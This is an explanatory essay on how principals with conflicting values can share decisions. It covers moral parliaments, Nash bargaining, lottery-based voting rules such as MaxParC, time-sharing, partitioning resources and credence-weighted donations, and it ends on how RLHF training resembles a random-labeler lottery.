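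The tool's developers, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, found similar differences in a version for groups of people with different values. Their paper *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* simulates six equally represented worldviews dividing a budget for fighting COVID-19. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gave everything to vaccine research, while Borda voting chose a campaign to increase the use of existing vaccines. Neither simulation tests proportional chances voting, since none of the tool's eight methods decides by a proportional draw. But they show that a parliament's decision can depend on its voting method as well as on the theories and their credences.

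### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid some of this vagueness by replacing the vote with the weighted Nash product. This gives a definite answer once someone has specified the options, the theories' utilities and the disagreement point. If two opposed theories face only two options, and disagreement would lead to a weighted draw, then the draw is also the solution.

A weighted draw already gives more to theories with higher credence, so using credences again as exponents in the Nash product counts them twice. Suppose two theories, with credences of 90% and 10%, can reach any pair of non-negative utilities whose squares add up to at most 1.

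| Disagreement point | Exponents in the Nash product | Larger theory's utility | Smaller theory's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted draw | Equal | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Weighted draw | Equal to credences | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 0 for both | Equal to credences | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Counting credence twice roughly halves what the smaller theory gets, although this is still more than its expected 0.10 from the draw. One participant in the online discussion of Bostrom's proposal therefore argued that theories should bargain as equals if they start from a weighted draw.

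Using the draw as the disagreement point also prevents fanaticism when a tiny theory and a large one face two options. A theory with 99% credence is guaranteed at least a 99% chance of its preferred option. Other disagreement points can remove this protection. Suppose disagreement would give the smaller theory its less favoured option, but give the larger theory an outcome far worse than either option. If, on the larger theory, the gap between that outcome and its less favoured option is more than 99 times the gap between the two options, maximising the Nash product selects the smaller theory's preferred option with certainty, because the larger theory's potential loss from disagreement outweighs its much higher credence.

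Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that their method can't distinguish some compromises from lotteries, because it considers only the expected utility each theory assigns to an option. If utilities are linear, dividing a charity budget in proportion to credence scores the same as tossing a weighted coin for the whole budget. They doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss.

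Partly for this reason, and partly because bargaining can give a different answer when someone combines separate choices, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They think the best argument for bargaining is that it resists fanaticism better. Kaczmarek and colleagues are less willing to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but rival moral theories may have no shared unit for calculating expected value.

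## Can a voting rule use a lottery to bring about consensus?

Under proportional chances voting, the delegates have to find a compromise and then trust each other to vote for it. Heitzig and Simmons wanted a rule that would make that trust unnecessary. They wanted each faction to control a share of the winning probability equal to its share of the voters, as under random dictatorship, but they also wanted a good compromise to win for certain, even when people vote strategically.

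In *Some chance for consensus* (2010), Heitzig and Simmons describe a committee of ten. Six members favour A, the status quo, and four favour B, but all ten like a third option, C, almost as much as their favourite. Suppose each member values her favourite at 1, C at 0.8 and the other side's favourite at 0.

### Why the rule needs chance

If a voting rule doesn't use chance, each option's probability of winning is either 0 or 1. So to control their shares of the probability, 60% for the six and 40% for the four, the six would need the power to make A win and the four the power to make B win. No rule can give both groups that power, so a rule without chance must leave at least one of them with less than its share.

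If the rule gives control to the majority, the compromise loses too, as it did when P could win a plurality vote. Some rules give control only to a larger faction. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) puts the threshold for Borda at two thirds of the voters. A compromise then has a better chance against a narrow majority, but a faction above the threshold still controls everything.

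### Unanimity, with a random ballot as the fallback

The simplest device gives each voter two ballots. She names a proposed consensus option on the first and her favourite on the second. If all ten consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, someone draws one of the second ballots at random, and the option on it wins.

The six now have to choose between C, worth 0.8 to them, and a draw worth 0.6. The draw is worth only 0.4 to the four, so everyone does better by naming C. The second ballot matters only if the consensus fails, so nobody gains by misstating her favourite on it.

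Ordinary consensus procedures give people worse incentives. The six can get A by objecting if the status quo stands whenever someone objects, or by waiting if the committee takes a majority vote after a deadline.

Heitzig and Simmons proved that if everyone prefers C to the draw, and no other option or lottery would suit them all better, then no group can gain by abandoning a unanimous vote for C, however well its members coordinate. But if two members name something other than C, neither can restore the consensus alone, so the members need to talk before they vote.

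One holdout can break the agreement. Suppose one of the six values C at only 0.5. She prefers the draw, so she blocks C and gains 0.1. The other five members of her faction lose 0.2 each, and the four in the other faction lose 0.4 each. Careless mistakes can also break the agreement. In a group of 100, if each voter has a 1% chance of filling in the consensus ballot wrongly, all 100 will agree only 37% of the time.

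Real disagreement is likely to be a bigger obstacle than carelessness. In simulations for the same paper, the most widely acceptable of three options was better than the draw for only 58% to 77% of voters on average, depending on the assumptions. With 24 options, the figure rose to between 78% and 100%. A rule that requires unanimity would make no use of most of that agreement.

### The Nash Lottery

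The *Nash Lottery* can make use of partial agreement. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100, and a computer finds the winning probabilities that maximise

Σᵢ ln(Σₓ *r*ᵢₓ*p*ₓ),

where *r*ᵢₓ is voter *i*'s rating of option *x*, and *p*ₓ is that option's chance of winning. The inner sum is the voter's expected rating of the result. This is the Nash product again, written with logarithms. Without the logarithm, the formula would describe a score vote, and one option would normally get all the probability.

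The logarithm makes power proportional. Suppose a fraction *s* of the voters give 100 to one option and 0 to everything else, while the remaining voters do the same for a rival option. If the first option's chance is *p*, the formula maximises *s* ln *p* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope, *s*/*p* − (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*), is zero when *p* = *s*. So 30% of the voters can secure a 30% chance for their favourite, whatever the others do. Heitzig and colleagues show that only the logarithm gives every group its proportional share.

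Voters can gain by understating how much they like a compromise, as with P's false claim about C, but if both sides do this, they can lose the compromise. Suppose two equal factions both value a compromise at 0.8. It wins for certain if each rates it at 50 or more, but if their ratings add up to less than 100, the result is a coin toss worth 0.5 to each.

The rule can also respond oddly to a change in ratings. In one example with two voters, the first rates three options at 50, 17 and 0, and the second rates them at 0, 75 and 100. The middle option gets a 75% chance and the first option 25%. If the first voter raises her rating of her favourite from 50 to 100, the middle option's chance falls to zero and her least favourite's rises from zero to 50%.

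### Maximal Partial Consensus

Heitzig and Simmons designed *Maximal Partial Consensus*, or MaxParC, to avoid these problems. It builds on a simpler rule in which voters approve as many options as they like. Someone then draws one ballot at random. Among the options approved on that ballot, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

The simpler rule encourages free riding. Suppose P, Q and R have five, three and two voters, and C is again worth 0.7 to P and 0.6 to Q and R. If all ten voters approve C, it wins for certain. But if R's two voters withdraw their approval, C's chance falls to 80% and R's favourite gets 20%. R's expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. P and Q could do the same, which would leave C with no chance of winning.

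MaxParC makes approval conditional on what the other voters do:

1. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 15 means "count me as approving this option if fewer than 15% of voters don't approve it". A rating of 0 means never, and 100 means that the voter approves the option in any case.
2. For each option, the organiser sorts the ballots from the lowest rating to the highest.
3. The organiser looks for the first ballot whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots before it. That voter and everyone after her count as approving the option.
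4. Someone draws one ballot at random. Of the options that this voter approves, the one with the most approvals wins.

Suppose every voter gives 100 to her own faction's favourite and 0 to the other two. P's voters rate C at 30, and Q's voters rate it at 25. One of R's voters rates it at 15 and the other, a holdout, at 0. The holdout's ballot comes first and fails the test, because its rating of 0 is not higher than the percentage of ballots before it, which is also 0. The next ballot passes, because its rating of 15 is higher than the 10% of ballots before it. C therefore has nine approvals, more than any faction's favourite. C wins unless the final draw picks the holdout, in which case R's favourite wins.

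| Ratings of C | Approvals for C | Winning chances |
|---|---|---|
| P 30, Q 25, R 15 and 0 | 9 | C 90%, R's favourite 10% |
| P 30, Q 25, R 10 and 0 | 8 | C 80%, R's favourite 20% |
| Everyone 5 | 10 | C 100% |
| Everyone 5, except one holdout at 0 | 0 | P's favourite 50%, Q's 30%, R's 20% |

In the first row, the holdout takes away only one voter's share of the probability. But free riding is still possible, as the second row shows. R's other voter lowers her rating from 15 to 10, so she no longer counts as an approver, and her expected utility rises from 0.64 to 0.68. P and Q rated C high enough that they still approve it without her.

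If everyone rates C at 5, nobody can exploit the others. R's voters would gain nothing by withdrawing, because everyone else would withdraw too, and R would be left with the draw, worth 0.2. Heitzig and colleagues use ratings of this kind to prove that no group can gain by deserting the compromise. But as the last row shows, a single holdout or mistake brings back the full lottery, just as under the unanimity rule. Voters can't both tolerate holdouts and deter them. If everyone rated C at 15, the others would still support it if one voter held out, but not if two did, so each voter would have a reason to be the only holdout.

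MaxParC's advantage over the unanimity rule is clearest when only some factions can agree. Suppose C is not available, but another option, Y, is worth 0.9 to P and Q and nothing to R. If P's and Q's voters rate Y at 25, they all approve it even though R's two voters refuse. Y then has an 80% chance of winning and R's favourite has 20%. P's expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.72 and Q's from 0.3 to 0.72, while R keeps the 0.2 it would get from the plain draw. Under the unanimity rule, R could block Y.

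The same option, Y, could displace C if both were available. C is worth 0.7 to P and 0.6 to Q, less than the 0.72 that each expects from an 80% chance of Y. P and Q would do better by leaving R out, and R's expected value would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The proof that C wins therefore requires that no group of factions has a private compromise worth more to its members than C, even after allowing for the outsiders' share of the probability.

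### Simulated voters

Heitzig and Simmons simulated voters' satisfaction under ten rules, including both new ones, across 2,587,812 decisions, each with 9 to 999 voters and three to nine options. A score of 100% would mean that every voter got her favourite.

| Rules | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, score voting, instant-runoff | about 67% |
| A simple Condorcet method, Nash Lottery, MaxParC | about 61% |
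| Random ballot, and two unanimity rules that fall back on it | about 57% |

*Condorcet methods* compare options head to head, and *instant-runoff* repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. The unanimity rules did no better than a plain random ballot, as expected if a single voter can block an agreement. Random ballot lost 10 percentage points compared with the best majority rules, and MaxParC recovered about 4 of them.

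MaxParC also relied less on chance than the Nash Lottery did. In the 2024 version of the results, the *entropy* of its lotteries, a standard measure of unpredictability, was about 56% of random ballot's, compared with about 77% for the Nash Lottery. The most likely option had a 69% chance on average under MaxParC and 56% under the Nash Lottery. The winner was certain in about 11% of cases under the Nash Lottery and only about 19% under MaxParC, although Heitzig and colleagues, who ran the simulation, write that MaxParC leaves coin flips to "rare occasions".

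MaxParC produced lower average utility than score voting, the best of the majority rules, but the difference was small by the measure the researchers chose. In more than 75% of the decisions, the gap in utility between the average voter and the worst-off voter under score voting was at least seven times the difference in average utility between the two rules. They conclude that the loss in average utility from a fairer rule is small compared with the inequality that majority rule creates. But they measured utility ex ante, before the lottery is drawn, so a coin toss between two rivals' favourites would count as perfectly equal.

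The results also depended on the pattern of preferences. Majority rules did best when voters and options were points in a space and voters strongly disliked distant options, because there was often a central option that most people preferred to a lottery. When preferences had no pattern, the lottery rules did better on a measure of welfare that penalises inequality.

Some of the simulated voters named only their favourite, some voted sincerely, and some followed rules of thumb based on opinion polls. Others tried changes to their ballots and kept those that helped, and the rest belonged to factions that worked out their best joint vote. Heitzig and Simmons based this mix partly on German and Irish elections, and also tested groups with a single type of voter. Strategic voters gained no clear advantage over those who named only their favourite.

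Some of these assumptions probably made agreement look too easy, and others too hard. Factions could calculate the effect of every possible change to their ballots, which real voters could not do. But factions never negotiated with each other, although the two new rules are meant to reward deals between them, and nobody changed their mind or proposed a new option.

### Tests with people

Heitzig and colleagues tested MaxParC in an online experiment that 616 people completed in 2021. In groups of five, participants chose among five ways of dividing points worth one US cent each. Three members of each group would gain most from a "majority option". The options also included compromises that no purely self-interested participant would choose if their vote alone decided. Participants played eight rounds with plurality voting and eight with MaxParC, then chose which rule to use for two more.

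About 32% chose MaxParC. If everyone had picked the rule that earned them more, the figure would have been 44.8%. People who found MaxParC difficult, or who were more often in the majority, were more likely to choose plurality. Average earnings were almost the same, at 36.3 points per round under plurality and 35.5 under MaxParC.

The experiment shows that many people can use the rule after brief instruction, but it provides little evidence of how real groups would reach a consensus. Participants could not communicate, and the groups changed every round. In 53% of the MaxParC rounds, at least one of the five players was a computer program that followed the theory's recommended voting strategy.

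The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where Heitzig works, has since built MaxParC into an app called vodle. Members of a group rate the options, see each option's chance of winning change as others vote, and can revise their ratings or add new options until a deadline. The institute finished a basic version in June 2022 and appealed for groups to try it. Members of such groups know each other and can talk, so their use of the app could provide the evidence that the experiment lacks.

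### Everyday decisions and momentous ones

Heitzig and Simmons recommend these rules mainly for group decisions that are frequent and not momentous. In their example, few newlyweds would toss a coin to decide which of them should rule the household. Tossing a coin for each everyday decision would be better, because less is at stake each time and the luck evens out. With MaxParC or the Nash Lottery, the couple would probably agree on most things and rarely need the coin.

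The simulation supports their caution. If the likeliest option has a 69% chance on average, another option wins about three times in ten. A housing cooperative choosing a paint colour can accept that more easily than a country choosing a constitution. The rules also guarantee a stubborn minority its share of the probability, so, like random dictatorship, they depend on excluding dangerous options from the ballot.

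However, the more people stand to lose from a draw, the stronger their reason to give a compromise a positive rating, and if everyone does so, no draw takes place. In the online experiment, more risk-averse participants were more likely to rate the full compromise highly. But a momentous decision also gives a holdout more power. If P, Q and R were settling everything at once with ratings of 5, one voter out of ten could replace R's guaranteed 0.6 with a 20% chance that R gets its way and an 80% chance that it gets nothing. Higher ratings would prevent that collapse but would give the holdout a 10% chance of deciding everything. For a single irreversible decision, the group would be safer using the threat of a draw to encourage negotiation and voting only after every member had publicly accepted the compromise.

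Heitzig and Simmons suggest using the same rules without a draw to distribute seats in a parliament or money in a budget. Each option's winning probability would become its share. If Y and R's favourite were political parties, Y would get 80% of the seats and R's favourite 20%.

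## How do lotteries, time-sharing and dividing resources differ?

*Fair mixing* centres on turning a winning probability into a share of seats or money. In it, Haris Aziz, Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin study rules that produce a *mixture*, a list of numbers that add up to 1. If an option's number is 0.2, the group can give it a 20% chance of winning, a fifth of the available time or a fifth of a budget. A television station could divide its broadcasting hours between languages this way, and a city could divide its funds between a library, a sports centre and a concert hall.

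In *A Probabilistic Approach to Voting, Allocation, Matching, and Coalition Formation*, Aziz (2020) writes that two people who want opposite outcomes can toss a coin, give each outcome half the time or, if the question keeps coming up, choose each outcome equally often. Since many people dislike settling important decisions by coin toss, Aziz suggests that mixtures of outcomes may be especially useful for sharing time and budgets.

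The three methods are interchangeable only under strong assumptions. If P, Q and R have linear values, don't mind when they get control and care only about their own part, a weighted draw, weighted turns and weighted shares are each worth 0.5 to P, 0.3 to Q and 0.2 to R. *Fair mixing* makes a similar assumption, that a person's utility is the total share of the options she likes. This assumption fits a chess club, where a member who can attend a fifth of the meetings gets about a fifth of the benefit. It fits a concert hall less well, because a fifth of the money may not be enough to build anything useful.

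Some rules are also easier to run as a lottery than as a division. Random serial dictatorship, in which voters take turns narrowing down the options in a random order, needs only one shuffle of the names. To divide a budget by the same probabilities, an organiser would have to average the results of every possible order, and 20 voters have about 2.4 billion billion orders. Nobody knows a fast general shortcut. The approval rule that MaxParC builds on needs no such averaging, because the organiser just adds up the voters' shares. *Fair mixing* shows that this rule never gives a lower total utility than random serial dictatorship.

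### One large draw or many small ones

If a single draw decides everything, R's share of control is either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. Suppose the principals instead split control into 10,000 equally important decisions and hold an independent draw for each, as an AI system could do for each query it receives. The standard deviation of R's share then falls by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to 0.004, and R has a 95% chance of making between about 19.2% and 20.8% of the decisions.

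The number of draws matters less if a few of them carry most of the stakes. If one of the 10,000 decisions mattered as much as all the others together, the standard deviation would be about 0.2, half that of a single draw. The draws must also stay independent. A principal that won an early decision about who can enter later draws could make the remaining 9,999 worthless to its rivals.

Heitzig and Simmons suggest that election experts have shown little enthusiasm for lottery methods because they mostly study important votes held several years apart, where luck has little chance to even out.

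Small draws remove most of the risk but don't produce a compromise. After 10,000 of them, P, Q and R would each get a share almost exactly equal to its weight, well short of what C offers each of them. Splitting a decision can even hide a good trade, as it did for Jenny when she considered whether to kill or let die separately from her donation. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person should treat any plan she can decide on now as one choice. Jenny can easily plan both choices together. P, Q and R could similarly negotiate over any group of decisions they can foresee and hold small draws for the rest.

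### Taking turns

A fixed rota removes luck from the amount of time each principal gets. But principals who would rather have benefits sooner don't value equal turns equally. Suppose two principals divide a century into two terms of 50 years, and each counts a benefit next year as worth 95% of the same benefit this year. The first term's share of the century's discounted value is

(1 − 0.95⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.93.

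That leaves 7% for whoever rules second. The same figures apply to principals who don't mind waiting but think the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year. The second principal would then have only about an 8% chance of ever taking over.

| Schedule | First principal's share of the value | Second principal's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years each | 93% | 7% |
| 13 years, then 87 years | 49% | 51% |
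| Alternate years | 51% | 49% |

Short turns solve most of the problem, but frequent handovers have drawbacks. If each handover used up a month of useful work, alternating every year would waste about eight years of the century. Rulers might also spend their turns undoing each other's work.

When principals discount the future differently, taking turns can be better for all of them than a lottery. Suppose one principal discounts at the same rate as before and the other values every year equally. If the impatient one rules for the first 30 years, it gets 79% of the century's value by its own reckoning, while the patient one gets 70% by ruling for the remaining 70 years. A coin toss for control of the whole century would be worth 50% to each.

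When people share a timetable, the organiser may also be able to discourage lying by excluding people from whatever they claimed not to want. Suppose a club schedules its meetings to maximise the smallest share of meetings that any member can attend. Ann can come on Mondays or Tuesdays, Ben only on Tuesdays and Cara only on Wednesdays. If all three are honest, the club holds half its meetings on Tuesdays and half on Wednesdays, so Ann can attend half. If Ann claims that she can come only on Mondays, each day gets a third of the meetings and she can attend two thirds of them. But if the club bars her from the Tuesday meetings, she can attend only one third. *Fair mixing* proves that nobody gains by lying under this scheduling rule if the organiser can exclude people in this way.

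Control over a government or a powerful AI system is harder to share by taking turns, because the first ruler can use its turn to stay in power. *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unclaimed resources in the solar system. It might gain a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the sun, and could then outgrow its rivals without attacking them. A principal that went first on a rota could do the same, leaving its successor with an office that no longer held real power.

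The first ruler could also do something irreversible without trying to keep power. If the animal welfarists ruled first and eliminated wild species, the deep ecologists would have none left to preserve when their turn came. Time-sharing is riskier than a single lottery because a principal with 1% of the weight, whose favourite policy would be disastrous, has only a 1% chance of winning the lottery but is guaranteed a turn eventually. So before the first turn begins, the principals have to agree on limits to what anyone may do while in charge.

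### Dividing the resource

A *partition* gives every principal a guaranteed share from the start, which principals with concave utility prefer to a lottery. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes an extreme version, in which superintelligent AI gives each person a simulated universe and keeps adjusting it to that person's wishes, instead of merging everyone's values in one AI system. People could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, and could leave through a kind of "divorce". Yampolskiy considers this strictly better than a single compromise for everyone except those who want other people's values to be less well served.

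That condition excludes many ordinary moral views, including the animal welfarists'. Yampolskiy expects that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world that contains the computers. Someone would also have to run that physical world and allocate computing power between the simulations. The parties would still have to share control there, although they might have less to argue about.

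Some choices can't be divided. In the flooded mine with giraffes in one shaft and canaries in the other, there isn't enough time or enough bricks to block both shafts fully. Splitting the bricks equally between the two moral theories would let debris wash into both shafts and kill all the animals, which is the worst result under both theories.

Shared goods cause a different problem, because each owner can wait for the others to pay. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives scientific research and defence against aliens as examples for a civilisation spread across many galaxies. On Earth, governments fund such goods through taxes, but independent owners could refuse to pay them.

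The essay also describes harms that could cross the borders of a divided cosmos. Owners might burn up much of what they claimed in a race to claim more. If physics allows it, one reckless settlement might start a process that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Even small risks add up across many settlements. If five million settlements each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of such a disaster, the chance of at least one would be more than 99%.

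Punishment would come too late to prevent these harms, since news of a crime might take millions of years to reach the nearest galaxy. Forethought therefore proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI "nightwatchman". It would remain stronger than anyone in the new settlement and enforce a short universal code against seizing others' property, destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale. It could also enforce contracts between distant owners and perhaps collect taxes for shared goods.

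A bad code could last forever, and identical nightwatchmen might all have the same fault. Using many different designs would avoid a common fault but make it more likely that at least one design failed. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. Even after dividing the resources, the owners would need a single code, though they could disagree about almost everything else. They would have to choose it by bargaining, voting or drawing lots.

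Harm to others doesn't by itself make a lottery better than a partition. Suppose two principals have linear values, and each values having full control at 1 and the other having it at −0.4. An equal split of the resource is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.3 to each, and so is a coin toss for all of it. Both could do better if each gave up the practices that offend the other. If this removed the harm and reduced the value of full control only from 1 to 0.9, an equal split would be worth 0.45 to each.

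The result changes if a principal objects as strongly to a small violation as to a large one. A partition then makes the violation certain, so half the resource is worth only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 to that principal, while the coin toss is still worth 0.3.

### Abuse inside a protected share

An enforceable partition also protects whoever commits abuses within their own part. Suppose an agreement on AI gave each great power a permanent share of space in proportion to its population. A dictator could then have unlimited power over an immense number of future people, and everyone else would have promised not to interfere.

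This problem arises in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Plan A* leaves the division of space to an epilogue and a supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team kept it out of the main text because they worried that discussing which kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off officials in Washington.

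*AI 2040 Plan A* has rules against slavery and torture, but its supplement acknowledges that even advanced AI might need to reflect considerably to define them precisely. In the online discussion of the scenario, one participant suggested adding a right to leave and thought a ban on brainwashing would be harder to write. A right to leave helps only people who are still able to want to leave. Another participant expected some religious believers to ask their AI systems to keep them faithful, and others to do the same to show loyalty.

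A defender of the plan replied that the most obvious alternative is an all-out contest between value systems, and that agreements to live and let live have worked better than most other ways of settling religious conflict. This is a good reason to prefer a partition to a war, but a weaker reason to make the partition permanent, because many of the people who would suffer under it haven't been born and have no say in the terms.

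Even if nobody abuses their power, the shares may not stay close to the original weights. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to letting people sell their claims, because the rich could buy up other people's galaxies. If lifespan is roughly proportional to the resources someone owns, a person with one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as a person with 1,000. The essay proposes banning these sales, but concedes that a ban would prevent some trades that both sides want.

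The essay also proposes allocating only nearby resources now and leaving more distant ones for later rounds. That would let people correct mistakes between rounds, but it could reward anyone who made copies of themselves to claim more shares. It suggests counting all the copies as one person.

### Splitting donations by credence

A charitable budget avoids many of these difficulties, because money is easy to divide and most charities don't interfere with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is giving away her fortune. Under one moral theory, she should buy deworming pills for distant children, and under another, she should support local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory.

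The usual advice to maximise expected choiceworthiness rarely supports such a split. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the first theory, on which a dollar does five times as much good in deworming as in soup kitchens, and 40% in the second, on which the reverse is true. If the two theories share a common scale, giving everything to deworming has an expected value of 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100 = 340, while a 60–40 split has an expected value of 308.

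Kaczmarek and colleagues defend the split with a bargaining model called *Moral Marketplace Theory*. Each theory has a representative, who owns a share of Jane's money equal to her credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like, and they make deals with each other only if both expect to gain. Jane's two representatives have nothing to trade, so each funds its own favourite, which splits the money in proportion to her credences.

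Unlike Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's method, the marketplace model recommends this split over a weighted coin toss even if the theories' values are linear, because each theory starts with a share of the money rather than a chance to control all of it. Someone who thinks theories deserve chances rather than property would have no reason to accept that starting point.

The case for an exact split also depends on the causes being independent. Suppose Jane instead has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours a programme that helps people have children, and anti-natalism, which favours contraception because it holds that creating people wrongs them. On each theory, Kaczmarek and colleagues give the favoured programme a value of 10, the opposing one −10 and bed nets against malaria 3. Splitting the money between the two opposed programmes is then worth 0 on both theories, because their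 effects cancel out. Spending it all on bed nets is worth 3 on both, so the representatives agree on bed nets.

Unequal credences produce a more complicated deal. If Jane had 70% credence in total utilitarianism, a proportional split would be worth 4 to that theory and −4 to anti-natalism. The utilitarian representative would reject spending everything on bed nets, because that is worth only 3 to total utilitarianism. Maximising the product of the two theories' gains over the split would put about 34% of the money into the fertility programme and 66% into bed nets. Both theories would do better than under the split, with about 5.4 for total utilitarianism and −1.4 for anti-natalism.

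Stakes matter too. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that the gift matters more than Jane's other moral decisions under both of her theories. If one theory gave much more weight to how she treated her family, for example, the two could trade influence, as Kira's delegates did over her dinner and her job.

The model can also limit how much morality demands. George has saved for a car and could give the money to a malaria charity instead. He has some credence in a theory that requires him to donate and more in a common-sense view that merely permits it. The common-sense representative can spend its share on the car, so George only has to donate a fraction of the money equal to his credence in the demanding theory.

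For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each representative a lottery ticket instead of money. In one case, a woman has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. Her other theory forbids it. The two representatives have nothing to trade, so the lottery gives a 10% chance that she pushes him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In their alternative, as in Bostrom's parliament, the representatives bargain as if the lottery would be drawn, but she then takes the most likely option, which here is not pushing the man.

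Large donors already divide money in a similar way. Open Philanthropy, set up to give away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, allocated some of its resources to each of several worldviews, which combined moral positions with beliefs about facts. It called this approach *worldview diversification*. Kaczmarek and colleagues find its stated reasons for the approach somewhat imprecise.

Splitting a budget is harder to justify by bargaining alone when the disagreement is about facts as well as values. Two donors who share values but disagree about which programme works can measure success on the same scale. If extra money is equally useful at any level of funding, they would expect the most good from the programme with the highest average result, and splitting the budget would only reduce risk. A foundation as large as Open Philanthropy has another reason to split, because the best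 opportunities in any one area run out. For small donors, however, a proportional share may be too small to pay for anything useful.

### Matching the method to the decision

| Kind of decision | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Many small, separate questions | A weighted draw for each | Similar stakes, and no result that affects later draws |
| Regular use of one facility | Short turns | Cheap handovers, and no way for a user to keep control |
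| Use of one asset by principals with different patience | Early turns for the impatient, longer late turns for the patient | An agreement that everyone expects to last |
| Resources for private purposes | Partition by weight | Common rules against harm to others and abuse within each part |
| Donations to independent causes | A split by credence | Shares large enough to be useful |
| Donations to causes that cancel out | Joint funding of a cause that both sides value | A trustworthy agreement |
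| One indivisible choice with a good middle option | Negotiated compromise | Enough information to find the option |
| One indivisible choice with no middle option | A single weighted draw | No catastrophic options on the menu |

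## Do AI training methods already hold a lottery among people's preferences?

An AI developer who collects judgements from thousands of people usually trains one model on all the judgements. Under certain conditions, that model is worth exactly as much to each person, on average, as a system that picks one of those people at random for every query and copies her choice, even though nobody draws lots.

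### Learning from pairs of answers

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people called labelers read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. Under the usual formula, the chance that a labeler prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−*g*), where *g* is the first score minus the second. If 60% of labelers prefer the first answer, the best fit for that pair is a *g* of about 0.41. Finally, developers train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

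This formula treats the 40% as if they were mistaken about a score that everyone shares. If they want something else, fitting the scores amounts to a collective decision.

### A random labeler for every query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, by Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, works out who gets their way when everyone's utility is linear. Each answer has features, such as length or warmth, and each person has a weight for every feature. A person's utility from an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it.

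For a query with two possible answers, let α be the list of differences between their features, and let θₙ be person *n*'s weights. Getting the first answer instead of the second is worth α·θₙ to her, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the model gives the first answer with probability *p*, she gains (*p* − ½)(α·θₙ) compared with a coin toss between the two. Her weights are the same for every query, so her average gain is

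*U*ₙ = θₙ·ψ, where ψ is the average of (*p* − ½)α over all queries.

The list ψ is the model's *impact*, and it is the same for everybody. Suppose a model picks the longer of two answers 80% of the time, and the longer one always has one extra unit of length. Its impact on length is 0.3. Someone who values a unit of length at 2 gains 0.6, and someone who values it at −1 loses 0.3. Welfare is linear in impact, so doubling the impact would double both the gain and the loss.

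Fitting a model to pooled labels means adjusting its weights until no small change improves the fit. At that point the average of (*q* − *p*)α is zero, where *q* is the share of labels for the first answer, so the model's impact equals the average of (*q* − ½)α. Drawing a random labeler for each query and copying her choice would have the same impact. The model can still differ from the labelers on particular queries, as long as the differences cancel out in every feature.

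The result depends on four conditions:

- People's utilities are linear in the features that the model uses.
- Users ask the same mix of queries that the labelers saw.
- Training reaches the best fit, with no extra penalty on large weights.
- The finished model gives each answer as often as the fitted formula predicts.

The random labeler becomes a random dictator if labelers always choose the answer they prefer and each labeler's share of the labels stays the same from query to query. Those shares are the weights in the lottery. Someone who supplies 2,000 labels has ten times the influence of someone who supplies 200, and people outside the pool have none. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers already set these weights implicitly when they decide who labels.

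The result changes if labelers sometimes choose the answer they like less, because how often they do so depends on how much they care. Suppose Dana and Eli disagree about every medical question and every request for a poem, and the two kinds of query are equally common. Getting their preferred medical answer is worth 10 to Dana and 1 to Eli, and the values are reversed for poems. If both always choose the answer they prefer, the model splits evenly on everything and neither does better than with a coin toss. If they instead choose as the formula predicts, each picks their preferred answer almost always when it is worth 10 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The model then follows Dana on about 63% of medical questions and Eli on about 63% of poems, and each gains about 0.6 per query on average over a coin toss.

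Dana could raise her gain to 0.67 by pretending to be certain about poems, which would leave Eli slightly worse off than a coin toss would. If Eli did the same, both gains would return to zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that hesitant labelers always gain by exaggerating, so pooled training rewards honesty only in the limit where everyone is already decisive.

### How optimisation removes the draw

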